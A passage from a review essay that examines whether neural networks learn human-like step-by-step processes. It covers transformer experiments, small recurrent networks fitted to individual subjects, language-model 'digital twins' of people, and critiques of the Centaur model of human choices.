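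Lin and colleagues then tested whether the model used the intermediate values by copying internal activity from a changed problem into the original one. In the example above, *d* is 15. Changing the first two steps to *a* = 4 + 1 and *d* = *a* + 10 changes *a* but leaves *d* at 15, whereas *a* = 4 + 1 and *d* = *a* + 4 makes *d* 9. Activity copied from the region between the second and third steps had little effect if *d* was the same in both problems and a much larger effect if it wasn't, as we would expect if the model stored the value of *d* there and used it in the next step. They also restricted how far back the model's attention could reach. The model failed completely when each position could reach only as far as the current step, but accuracy recovered quickly once positions could reach the previous result.

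Together, these experiments are good evidence of simulation, but only of a narrow process. Each step in these problems uses the result of the step before, so the model never has to work out which earlier line a letter refers to, as a person would if the lines were out of order.

When Lin and colleagues shuffled the lines in training, the model no longer learned the steps. It solved only about 40% of five-step problems, and did no better when the test problems were in order. Its mistakes suggest that it used a surface shortcut, collecting the numbers with their signs and adding them up in any order. This works for *a* = 6 + 2, *b* = *a* − 3, *c* = 4 + *b*, where the answer is 6 + 2 − 3 + 4. But if the middle line is *b* = 3 − *a*, the 6 and the 2 have to be subtracted, and the model can only find this out by following the chain. On five-step problems in calculation order, its accuracy was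 92% when no line subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did. The accuracy of the model trained on ordered problems varied only slightly in this way, even with seven steps.

The shortcut didn't fit even the training data well. A quarter of the lines after the first subtracted a variable, so only about a third of five-step problems had no such lines. Training kept penalising the model on the rest, but the model still didn't find the general method. The same pattern appeared with more data and with other models, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, showed a similar weakness when it had to answer directly.

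Some networks might learn the step-by-step process with enough training. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained transformers from scratch on symbolic problems with several linked steps. The networks first memorised answers, then solved new problems like the training ones, and eventually did well across different distributions.

### Absorbing written steps into the network

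Another way to encourage human-like steps is to train a network on written steps and then remove them. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) first trained transformers to write out every state of an automaton over 15 to 25 inputs. Most of the automata were counters that wrap around after a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. Training then removed the written states one at a time, usually starting with the earliest, until the network had to give the final state immediately. The paper compares this to a person who learns to drive by thinking about each movement and eventually does it without thinking.

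Networks trained only on the final states failed. Those that wrote out every state succeeded, and their accuracy fell little or not at all when the inputs were unusually large numbers. Networks that learned to write the steps and were then trained to leave them out were often just as accurate on inputs like those in training, but much less likely to succeed on unusually large ones. In two runs that Tsilivis and colleagues followed in detail, accuracy on unusually large inputs fell further as training removed more of the written steps.

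The results suggest that the networks did not assign each step to its own layer, although those with enough layers could in principle have done so. Even a network with a single layer could absorb the steps. When Tsilivis and colleagues compared networks with roughly the same number of weights, those with 4 wide layers succeeded more often than those with 25 narrow ones, although only the narrow ones had a layer for each of the 25 steps. This is indirect evidence, since deep, narrow networks may be harder to train.

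The pattern of difficulty supports the same conclusion. Counters that wrapped around at 11 or 13 were harder to absorb than those that wrapped around at 14, 15 or 16. There is no obvious reason why 13 should be harder than 15 for a step-by-step method, and the number made no apparent difference when the networks wrote out the steps. But a network can count to 15 by keeping separate counts that wrap around at 3 and at 5, and it can't split 13 in this way. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that splitting allows a smaller network and conjecture that this is why such counters are easier to absorb.

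They suspect that accuracy on unusual inputs falls for much the same reason as in the parity experiments. With written steps, the network only adds two small numbers at a time and wraps the result around. Without them, it has to wrap around the sum of many numbers, and training covers only some of the possible sums. A proof in the same paper fits this explanation. In it, a simplified one-layer transformer has to find the parity of an unknown selection of digits, which is very hard to learn from final answers alone. The written steps give the parity of the first relevant digit, then of the first two, and so on. As training removes these steps, the network adds one relevant digit after another to a single sum. Once they are gone, it gives the right answer for every possible input without computing any of the intermediate parities, because its designers built in the function that determines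 whether a sum is even or odd, so the network doesn't have to learn it from examples.

Tsilivis and colleagues also tried an alternative to removing the steps gradually. They trained networks on a mixture of examples with many, few or no written steps, each labelled with how long the answer should be. A single network could then either answer at once or write out all the steps, and it did better on unusual inputs when it wrote them out. The networks trained by gradually removing the steps showed no such improvement.

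### What this means for human answers

Training a network to give correct answers doesn't favor the sequence of steps that produced them. In experiments by Li and colleagues, changing the order of the training examples was enough to change which of two mechanisms the network learned, and neither followed the original steps. If this can happen when the training data include every state of the machine being modeled, a network's accurate prediction of people's answers is little reason to think that it has learned the steps people follow.

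People, unlike these machines, make mistakes, and mistakes can reveal something about the steps. If the clerk tends to slip when his balance passes 100, his errors depend on balances that the final figure doesn't reveal, so a network that tracks those balances can predict him better than one that ignores them. But the network still wouldn't have to simulate him. It could combine entries in groups, with each combined rule giving probabilities for the final balance instead of a single figure.

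The results are mixed for Wyeth's proposal to emulate a person. The networks that wrote out each step held up best in unfamiliar conditions, as he would expect of a simulation. But these transformers simulated the process only when the inputs came in the order of the steps and the network had enough layers for them, or when the training data included the written steps. Most records of human behaviour lack both the order and the written steps. Wyeth's brain recordings might supply some of this missing information, but none of these experiments used such data.

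## Networks fitted to individual people

Researchers can look up an automaton's intermediate states but not a person's, so they have to judge a model of a person by how well it predicts that person and by whether its workings look plausible. Two groups have tried to model people one at a time. One trains very small recurrent networks on choices in a single simple game and then examines the network's state. The other gives a large language model a long record of what someone has said and asks it to answer as that person would.

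### Learning which button pays

In a reward-learning task, someone chooses repeatedly between options whose chances of giving a reward change without warning. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had people press a left or right button to win chocolates or crackers. In each 40-second block, one button gave a reward on between 8% and 25% of presses and the other on 5%. People pressed about 110 times per block and had to find the better button by trial and error.

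Psychologists often model such choices with Q-learning, which keeps a value *Q* for each option. After each choice, it moves the chosen option's value part of the way towards the result: *Q* becomes *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*), where *r* is 1 for a reward and 0 otherwise, and *α* is the learning rate. If *α* is 0.2, a value of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a reward and falls to 0.4 without one. The higher an option's value compared with the other's, the more likely the model is to choose it.

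A recurrent network has a state *h*, a short list of numbers, rather than built-in values. It computes each new state from the old one, the last choice and the result. In one common design, *h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ)*n*ₜ + *z*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁, where *n*ₜ is a candidate for the new state and *z*ₜ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state to keep. Q-learning is a special case in which *n* is the result and *z* is always 1 − *α*. In the network, both *n* and *z* can depend on the current state, so it could learn quickly when its state favors no option and slowly when its state strongly favors one. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the state changes during the game.

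Dezfouli and colleagues tested 34 people with depression, 33 with bipolar disorder and 34 healthy people. They trained one network for each group, so each network modelled a typical member of its group. The networks predicted the choices of people left out of training better than several versions of Q-learning and a regression on past choices and rewards did.

The researchers then let the networks play the game themselves, in closed-loop runs. The networks had not been trained to seek rewards, but they still chose the better button more often than the other, though by a smaller margin than people did. They also reproduced an odd pattern seen in healthy and depressed people, who were *less* likely to press the same button again just after it had earned a reward. Ordinary Q-learning can't produce this, because a reward always raises the value of the chosen button. People still came to favour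 the better button, because their tendency to switch weakened as they collected more rewards from it.

In the bipolar group, 45% of the runs on one button lasted a single press, compared with 17% in the healthy group, and short runs tended to follow other short runs. Dezfouli and colleagues fed the networks a sequence that ended in quick switches and let them continue. The depression and bipolar networks kept alternating, while the healthy network settled on one button.

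These runs are good evidence that the networks' own choices didn't quickly lead them into unhuman behaviour. They are weaker evidence about how the networks made those choices. As the paper points out, a network fitted to many people might use someone's first few choices to infer whether they learn quickly or slowly, then adjust its later predictions. The person presumably doesn't do this. Yudkowsky makes the more general point that predicting someone can involve work that the person doesn't do.

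### One network per subject

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted a separate network to each animal or person, using eight existing datasets from six tasks. Some were two-stage tasks, in which a choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and each place has its own changing chance of a reward. A subject who is rewarded after reaching the less likely place has to work out whether to credit the choice or the place.

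| Task | Subjects | Choices or rounds recorded | Network units that predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, payoffs reverse | 2 monkeys, 10 mice | 15,500 and 67,009 in total | 1–2 for most individuals |
| Two-stage | 4 rats, 10 mice | 33,957 and 133,974 in total | 1–2 for most individuals |
| Two-stage, links between choices and places also reverse | 17 mice | 230,237 in total | 1–4, depending on the individual |
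| Three options, payoffs reverse | 1,010 people | 160 each | 5–20 |
| Four options, payoffs drift | 918 people | 150 each | 5–20 |
| Two-stage, with a second choice at each place | 1,961 people | 200 each | 5–20 |

The comparison included more than 30 classical models for the animals and more than ten for the people. On choices not used in training, the small networks beat every classical model that had the same number of changing variables, though Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was sometimes modest. A network with one or two units carries little information from one trial to the next, but it has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, whereas the classical models have 2 to 10 parameters.

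Fitting all those weights requires a lot of data. A network trained on one subject alone needed between 500 and 3,000 choices to outperform the classical models, and the human experiments recorded at most 200 per person. The researchers therefore used distillation. They trained a larger "teacher" network on all the subjects, with a label for each, then trained a small "student" network to match the teacher's predictions for one subject. For one mouse they examined closely, this reduced the data needed from 3,000 choices to 350. Because the teacher learns from everyone, each small human network also partly reflects how other people choose.

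### Reading the state

A state of one or two numbers is small enough to plot. For the one-unit networks, Ji-An and colleagues measured preference as the log odds of choosing option A over option B. They plotted how it changed after a reward or a failure on each option.

Q-learning and Bayesian models predict different plots. In Q-learning, a failure moves the preference towards indifference, and an unexpected reward changes it a lot. A Bayesian model, which tracks the probability that each option is currently the better one, treats a failure on A like a success on B, and a single surprise hardly changes its preference if that preference is already strong. The network fitted to one monkey looked much more like Q-learning, except that its learning rate changed with the strength of its preference, a feature that none of the classical models in the comparison had.

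Networks with two units revealed another unexpected rule. In the monkey's network, the value of a failed option moved towards the value of the other option, instead of towards zero as in ordinary Q-learning. Suppose the values of A and B are 0.8 and 0.4, the learning rate is 0.25, and A keeps failing. In ordinary Q-learning, A's value falls to 0.6, then 0.45, then about 0.34, at which point the model prefers B. Under the monkey's rule, A's value would fall to 0.7, then 0.63, then 0.57, and it would never drop below 0.4. Failures on A could therefore make the monkey indifferent, but they could not by themselves make it prefer B. When the researchers added this rule to a Q-learning model, it predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the two-unit network did.

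Some rats and mice became indifferent after winning through an unusual transition, and this pattern was stronger in animals that did better at the task. When people played the three-option game, the result of a choice also changed their preferences for the options they hadn't chosen. Adding such effects to the classical models improved their predictions too.

### Why the plots don't identify the process

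A rule can describe exactly how someone's preferences change even if the person doesn't follow it. Suppose one person keeps a running value that starts at 0 and has a learning rate of 0.5, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as 0. A win, a loss and another win take the value to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.625. Another person might keep no running value and simply remember the three results. If they gave the latest result a weight of one half, the one before a quarter and the first an eighth, they would also reach 0.5 + 0 + 0.125 = 0.625. If the weights keep halving for older results, the two people would have the same choice probabilities after any history, so no amount of choice data could show which method each person uses.

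The step-by-step form of the network's rule is also weak evidence, because the design of a recurrent network guarantees it by letting the network use the past only through its state.

Ji-An and colleagues checked their method on artificial players whose algorithms they knew. The fitted networks predicted these players as well as the true algorithms did, and the best network had the right number of changing variables. This is reassuring, but the players were Q-learning and Bayesian models of the kind the method was meant to recover. They also warn that the method can underestimate the number of variables if some change very slowly, and overestimate it if they interact in complicated ways.

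The plots are more useful for ruling theories out. One subject was an AI agent trained to win as many rewards as possible in a two-stage task. Earlier researchers had taken patterns in such agents' choices as evidence that the agents used a model of where choices lead, but the plot of this agent's preferences looked like Bayesian inference instead. Response times or brain activity might distinguish between processes that produce the same choices. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that their networks may help to predict brain activity, but they tested the networks only on choices.

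### Language models given a person's record

In this research, a "digital twin" of a person is usually a general-purpose language model with a long record of that person in its prompt. The model's weights contain nothing specific to the person. Wyeth expects prompted models like this to generalise poorly.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first large tests. An AI system interviewed about 1,000 American adults for two hours each about their lives and opinions, and the participants then completed surveys, economic games and experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again. The original 2024 version of the study reported that simulations based on the interviews predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as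 accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers.

Results in a later revision of the study show that this figure is less impressive than it sounds. The revision uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and leaves out survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

| How the answer was predicted | Same answer as the person | As a share of the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
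| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Claude, given demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants | 72.6% | 91% |
| Smaller language model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

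Giving everyone the most common answer achieves 75% of the retest figure, which measures how consistent people are with their own earlier answers. This baseline is 20.2 points below the retest figure, and the simulation with the fullest record closes about two thirds of that gap, so the record helps the model predict the individual.

But the decision trees, an ordinary statistical method that finds patterns linking people's answers, did just as well without simulating thought. They had an advantage, since they learned from other participants' answers to the same question they were predicting. Even so, their score shows that this level of accuracy doesn't require anything like a person's reasoning.

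Park and colleagues found that the language model sometimes took its answer from something the person had said in the interview on another topic, and sometimes deduced it. For example, if someone mentioned being enrolled in school, the model could infer that they probably had no job and so no supervisor. The student would know this without deducing it, whereas the model was reasoning about the student from the outside.

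The extra information didn't help with the economic games, in which people divided or invested real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the fullest record were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulations too often picked whatever would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

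### A test on new questions

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset of more than 2,000 people who each answered over 500 questions. Digital twins built from it predicted answers left out of the prompt about 87% as accurately as the people themselves repeated them. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

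*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), by the team behind the dataset, reports 19 new studies with the same people on topics such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods. It compares people's responses with their twins' on 164 outcomes and scores accuracy by how close the answers are. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is one step off out of a possible six, which gives an accuracy of 0.83.

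| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal details | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full record was no better than 14 demographic details on accuracy, but it showed some benefit on correlation. Correlation measures whether the twins that gave higher answers belonged to the people who gave higher answers, which accuracy can miss. If four people answer 4, 5, 5 and 6, a model that predicts 5 for everyone has an accuracy of 0.92 but doesn't distinguish between them. A correlation of 0.20 is still low. Part of the shortfall must come from people changing their answers from one week to the next, which no model can predict.

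These results look much worse than those in Park's revised study, where the simulation with the fullest record agreed more often with the person (73%) than with a simulation that knew nothing about them (64%). The studies differ in at least two ways. Peng and colleagues used an earlier language model, and many of their questions were about new material, while Park's were mostly standard attitude questions. The poor results in Park's economic games suggest that the type of question matters even with a newer model.

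### Writing out the person's state

In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how particular people would reply to news stories, blog posts, emails and other messages. They suspected that a model trained to imitate replies would mostly learn surface features, such as a fondness for emojis, and miss what the person thought.

Their system, HumanLM, therefore learns both to write the reply and to describe six aspects of the person's state: beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and communication style. For a news story about a wildfire, it might write that the person feels for the victims and is angry with the government. Another language model then scores how well the description fits the person's actual reply, and these scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Once trained, HumanLM reasons about the person's state before writing a reply.

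The researchers tested HumanLM on 216,000 replies from 26,000 people. For most of these replies, the system received a short profile based on at most 20 of the person's earlier replies. A language model, different from the one used in training, scored how well each generated reply matched the real one in content and attitude. On a scale from 0 to 100, HumanLM averaged 13.2 and the model it was built from averaged 9.5. Training that original model only to imitate people's actual replies lowered its average to 6.5. The resulting model matched people's tone well, but its replies were too long and often took the opposite side from the real person.

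The imitator was trained to give the actual words a high probability, and it may have done this well, whereas HumanLM's training rewarded almost exactly what the test measured. Every method also scored low, though a perfect score would be unrealistic because people wouldn't reproduce their own replies perfectly either.

Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to reply to a Reddit post and then compare their reply with three simulated ones. HumanLM's reply got the top similarity rating from 41% of them, ahead of the model it was built from (31%) and a version trained with reinforcement learning on replies alone (28%). None of the three replies came from a model trained by plain imitation, so only the language-model judges compared that method with HumanLM. The paper gives two figures, 56% and 69%, for the share of people who found HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to theirs.

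HumanLM's written states look like the intermediate states that a simulation would need. But the judge could compare them only with the person's reply, so a state scored high if it described the reply well. Someone might write an angry comment because they were angry or because angry comments attract attention, and the same description would fit both. Wu and colleagues found that replies tended to score higher when the states for goals and stance also scored higher. A stronger test of whether HumanLM relies on its written states would be to change the stance partway through and see whether the reply changed with it.

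### Staying like the same person

A survey tests a twin on one question at a time, so it can't show whether the twin would contradict itself after hours of conversation. Some of the data for HumanLM come from conversations with AI assistants, each 5 to 10 turns long. But the model predicted only the next message, given the real conversation before it, so its mistakes couldn't accumulate. HumanLM's advantage over the best alternative was also smallest on these conversations, at about 4%.

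A twin can also be too consistent. In Park's study, people changed about one answer in five within two weeks, so a twin that never changed its answers would be more consistent than the person it was meant to copy. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier work with reinforcement learning rewarded models for staying consistent with a described persona. That might produce a stable character that doesn't match the person. A faithful twin would have to vary its answers on the questions where the person's answers vary, and change its views in response to the same things the person would.

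Dezfouli's networks came closer to a test of this, because they played whole blocks of the game in which their own choices determined the results they got. But the comparison was between groups, so it couldn't show whether a network kept behaving like one particular person.

### Why the small networks do better

The two kinds of model have very different amounts of evidence about how an individual responds to any one situation. A monkey in the two-option task made thousands of choices in the same few situations, so the network could learn how the monkey responded to each. A twin may be given 500 answers, but each is to a different question. To answer a new one, the model has to rely on what it learned about people in general, which may be why the twins in Peng's study did little better than demographic profiles.

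More information of the same kind doesn't necessarily help much. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview at random, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Adding survey answers to the full interview raised accuracy to 72.8%. The range of situations a record covers may therefore matter more than its length.

The hidden state also differs in size. In the two-option task, one or two numbers were enough to predict most animals' choices as well as any network could, while predicting people's choices in somewhat richer games took 5 to 20. Nobody knows how many would capture everything that affects how someone replies to a news story. HumanLM's six aspects are categories its designers chose, and nothing in the results suggests they are complete.

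None of these studies varied the amount of data, the range of situations and the size of the state separately, so how much each one matters is uncertain. The studies also measured success differently, testing whether the small networks predicted better than simple models of the same game and whether the twins' answers matched people's answers to many kinds of questions. Wyeth's emulation would need the range of the twins, the detail of the small networks, and far more data about one person than any of these studies had. Pooling data can partly make up for the shortage, as distillation did for the small networks and as training on ten million human choices did, on a much larger scale, for the language model Centaur. But pooled data mainly show what people have in common, and an emulation also has to capture how one person differs from the rest.

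## Centaur, a language model trained on ten million human choices

Centaur is a large language model that psychologists fine-tuned on people's choices in 160 experiments. Unlike the small recurrent networks in the previous section, which each learned a single game, Centaur has to predict choices in many tasks, including gambles, memory tests and learning games. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* as a model that can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Critics soon objected that it might mostly be continuing the pattern of each person's earlier choices.

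### Experiments written out as text

Psych-101, the training dataset, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Binz and colleagues wrote out each person's session as text, starting with the instructions, followed by the trials in order. In a slot-machine game, each line records which machine the person chose and how many points they won or lost. In a gambling experiment, it lists the two lotteries on offer and then the person's pick. A model that reads up to a given choice therefore has a record of what the person had seen and done before it.

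The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They froze those weights and trained only small sets of new ones added to the model's layers, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Nearly all of Centaur's computation therefore still uses the weights Llama had before this training. The training made one pass through the collection and penalised errors only on the parts of the text that recorded people's choices.

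### How well Centaur predicts people

Binz and colleagues score a model by the same penalty that training reduces, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. If the model gave 0.8 to the lottery someone picked, the penalty is 0.22 with natural logarithms. If it gave both lotteries 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. A model that gives 0.8 to the person's choice on four trials and 0.2 on a fifth has penalties of 0.22 four times and 1.61 once, for an average of 0.50.

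Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment, and the first test was to predict the choices of the other 10%. The baselines were Llama before fine-tuning and cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The other tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model | Equal probability for every option |
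|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | varies |
| Familiar game, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Slot machines, three instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none | 1.61 if there were five options |

Centaur's penalty of 0.44 on new people means that it typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice they made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment, but the comparison somewhat favored it. Each cognitive model had one set of parameters for everybody, so it couldn't adjust for a person who was unusually cautious or quick to learn, whereas Centaur could pick this up from the person's earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually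 fit such models to each individual.

The new cover story replaced the spaceships in a two-stage game with magic carpets. Centaur still scored well, so it wasn't relying on a rule tied to the spaceship wording. The three-machine game changed the task's structure. The cognitive model did badly on it, but its parameters came from a game with two machines.

The logic result is harder to interpret. The questions came from material for the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five options. If every response in the data was a choice among five, a model that gave each option a 20% probability would have scored slightly better than Centaur. Fine-tuning clearly improved on Llama, but the improvement may partly have come from making Llama less overconfident. The New York Times (2025) reported that Centaur tended to do well on the questions people got right and fail on the ones they found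 hard.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six more kinds of task, including moral dilemmas and economic games. It had a lower penalty than Llama on all of them, although on one the difference could easily have been due to chance. All these scores are evidence that Centaur generalises to some new tasks, but they measure only its output.

### Response times and brain scans

Two further results come closer to internal process, and the first uses response times. People tend to take longer when they are less sure which option to choose, so Binz and colleagues checked whether people were slower on trials where a model was less certain. With two options, a model is most uncertain when it gives each 50%, and much less uncertain when it gives them 95% and 5%. Across nearly four million responses, a statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response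 times, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the cognitive models. These figures include differences between generally fast and slow people, so uncertainty alone explains a smaller share of the variation.

The result shows that Centaur's probabilities carry information about response times as well as choices. But the researchers calculated Centaur's uncertainty from those probabilities, so any model that produced the same probabilities would predict response times equally well, even if it computed them in a way unlike human thinking.

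For the brain comparison, Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain activity in scans of 94 people, each of whom had made 300 choices in the two-stage game. They fitted a separate formula for each person and brain region, then tested it on a part of the session they had left out. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's in every layer they compared, and a conventional cognitive model did much worse than either. Centaur had learned only from text, so its training had not directly rewarded similarity to brain activity.

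The predictions were most accurate for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed the buttons with their right hands. Binz and colleagues suggest that this may be because Centaur predicts choices well. A network that anticipates which button someone will press, by whatever method, can help predict activity in that region. Centaur also did better than Llama in two regions that earlier research had linked to learning from rewards. This result is more interesting, though Centaur's prompt included the rewards.

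In a second set of scans, taken while five people read sentences, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007 on average. Like a probe without a causal intervention, neither comparison shows whether the model uses the information that predicts brain activity.

### Why earlier choices predict later ones

Suppose a gambling experiment always puts the safer lottery on button J. Half the participants are cautious and press J on 90% of trials, and the other half press it on only 10%. Before someone's first choice, a predictor can do no better than 50%. If the person presses J, they are 90% likely to be cautious, so the chance of J on the next trial is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After three presses of J, that chance is almost 90% and the expected penalty has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.33, without the predictor needing to know that J stands for a lottery.

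Habits within a session also help a model predict choices. In a reversal game, one of two machines pays out more often until the payoffs swap without warning. Suppose someone stays with the first machine for just over 50 trials, notices the change and stays with the second until trial 100. A rule that assigns a 95% probability to repeating the last choice would have an average penalty of only 0.08, even though it ignores every reward. It would be badly wrong about the one switch, which is the behaviour the game is meant to reveal. Past choices can also indicate past rewards, because someone who keeps choosing a machine has probably been winning with it.

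This makes high accuracy weak evidence that a model has learned how people do a task. Using earlier choices is still reasonable, because people have stable preferences and repeat themselves, and a faithful model of a person would reproduce both. But Centaur, like Dezfouli's networks, may have to infer what kind of person someone is from her choices, which she doesn't do herself.

### Taking the task out of the prompt

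In two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between earlier and later payments, Centaur's lead over the cognitive models came from using earlier trials. Binz and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling for these experiments, the best score any model could get given the randomness in people's answers. Centaur substantially exceeded it, which was possible because the estimate treated each question separately, while Centaur could use the rest of the session. When the researchers made Centaur predict each answer separately too, it only matched the cognitive models and got about halfway to the ceiling.

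In the preprint *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu's central criticism is that Centaur may predict choices from the record of earlier choices rather than from the task. They tested the two kinds of information separately and found that Centaur could still beat cognitive models when the prompt contained no information about the task. In other tasks, Centaur fell behind those models when Xie and Zhu removed the choice history. These results are a good reason not to treat Centaur's lead as evidence that it represents the task better than the cognitive models do.

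Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had best fit people's choices. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with one to always output J, regardless of the rest of the text. They then measured how much probability Centaur gave to people's actual choices, not how often it picked J. If Centaur had followed the instruction to output J, its fit to people's choices should have fallen sharply.

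Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or the misleading order. It beat them on two when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Yet it did significantly better with the original prompt than in any of the three altered conditions, so it was using some of the information they had removed.

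The misleading instruction to press J is a less clear test than it seems, because Liu and Ding left in the record of the session, where the participant went on making normal choices. A good predictor who read that instruction, followed by a long record of someone ignoring it, would expect the person to keep ignoring it. Deleting the instructions has a similar problem, because a person could work out much of the task from the remaining text. In a gardening game, for example, that text describes each tree and how many points it earned.

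In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says the broader research programme is still viable, because Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and Centaur did best with its context intact. But he thinks they have shifted the burden of proof. Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the criticism and had not heard back before publication.

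The widest test so far comes from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained their own smaller models on Psych-101 and ran the removal tests on eight of them in 27 experiments. The eight models had between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. Oh and Gobet measured retention, the share of a model's advantage over chance that remains after a change to the prompt. With *k* options, retention is (log *k* − new penalty) / (log *k* − original penalty). If the penalty in a two-option task rose from 0.44 to 0.48, retention would be 0.84.

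| What the prompt contained | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices, with vague phrases such as "some points" in place of what people saw and won | −0.12 |
| Choices only, with a minimal list of the available buttons | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions lowered Centaur's performance only slightly, as in Liu and Ding's tests. Hiding what people saw and what happened to them removed all of its advantage. Choice history alone was enough in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average. Xie and Zhu's finding and Liu and Ding's therefore both seem real, but only for some tasks. Liu and Ding had also picked the tasks where Centaur fitted people best, and history may be especially informative in those tasks.

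A model with no useful information could score zero by giving every option the same probability, so a negative score means that the model was confidently wrong. The vague phrases were unlike anything in the training data, which may explain some of the drop in score. To find out how much choices alone can predict, researchers would have to train a new model on choices alone. Oh and Gobet didn't run these tests on Centaur itself, which is five times the size of their largest model.

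Oh and Gobet then shuffled the earlier trials. This hardly changed the models' predictions in an experiment where people pick the odd one out of three objects, and where each trial is independent of the others. It changed them considerably in an experiment on delayed payments, where each offer depends on the person's previous answer. Oh and Gobet take this as evidence that the models adapt to the structure of the task. But a model that ignored earlier trials would also produce the first result, and one that relied on the latest few choices could produce the second.

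### Letting Centaur make the choices

In a closed-loop run, a model can't rely on a real person's choices to make its predictions. Binz and colleagues tried three of these runs, which they call open-loop. In the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines in short or long games, and exploring is more useful when many choices remain. Centaur scored about as high as people did, averaging 54.1 points to their 52.8, and showed a similar tendency to try the machine it had less information about.

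In the two-stage game, some people repeat choices that led to a reward, while others take into account how they reached the reward. Centaur's simulated players included both kinds and mixtures of the two, so it wasn't just imitating an average participant. In the last test, participants played a game where they learned to predict another player's moves. Like the original volunteers, Centaur did much better when the moves came from people (64% correct) than when they came from an artificial player with matched statistics (35%).

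These results are better evidence about process than scores on records of human choices, because a rule that repeated the last choice would be unlikely to produce them. But they cover three games and only a few summary statistics in each.

Namazova and colleagues got much worse results when they ran Centaur on a reversal game. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the payoffs swapped after trial 50. People usually switch machines within several trials of the swap. Centaur shifted its choices only weakly on average. In some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. A version of Llama without the fine-tuning on human choices adapted better, even though Centaur had been better at predicting the choices of a simple learning model in the same game. The fine-tuning had apparently improved prediction but made the behaviour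 less human.

They also ran the horizon task and found that, unlike people's choices, Centaur's didn't depend on the length of the game. Centaur also didn't pick the better machine more often as a game went on. This partly conflicts with Binz's finding of human-like exploration. The two groups used different statistics, and similar average winnings don't guarantee a similar pattern of choices within each game. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101, participants must discover a sorting rule that later changes. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking with the old rule and by losing track of the right one.

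Centaur's own choices may still be useful for simpler experiments. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur in place of volunteers in fifty experiments on choices between pairs of options, with 25 simulated participants in each. The study then tested theories built from these choices on ten experiments with people, and reports that such theories can generalise to humans. It scored theories by how often they picked each option in a pair, which is much easier to predict than the point at which someone will notice that the payoffs have changed.

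### Memory without human limits

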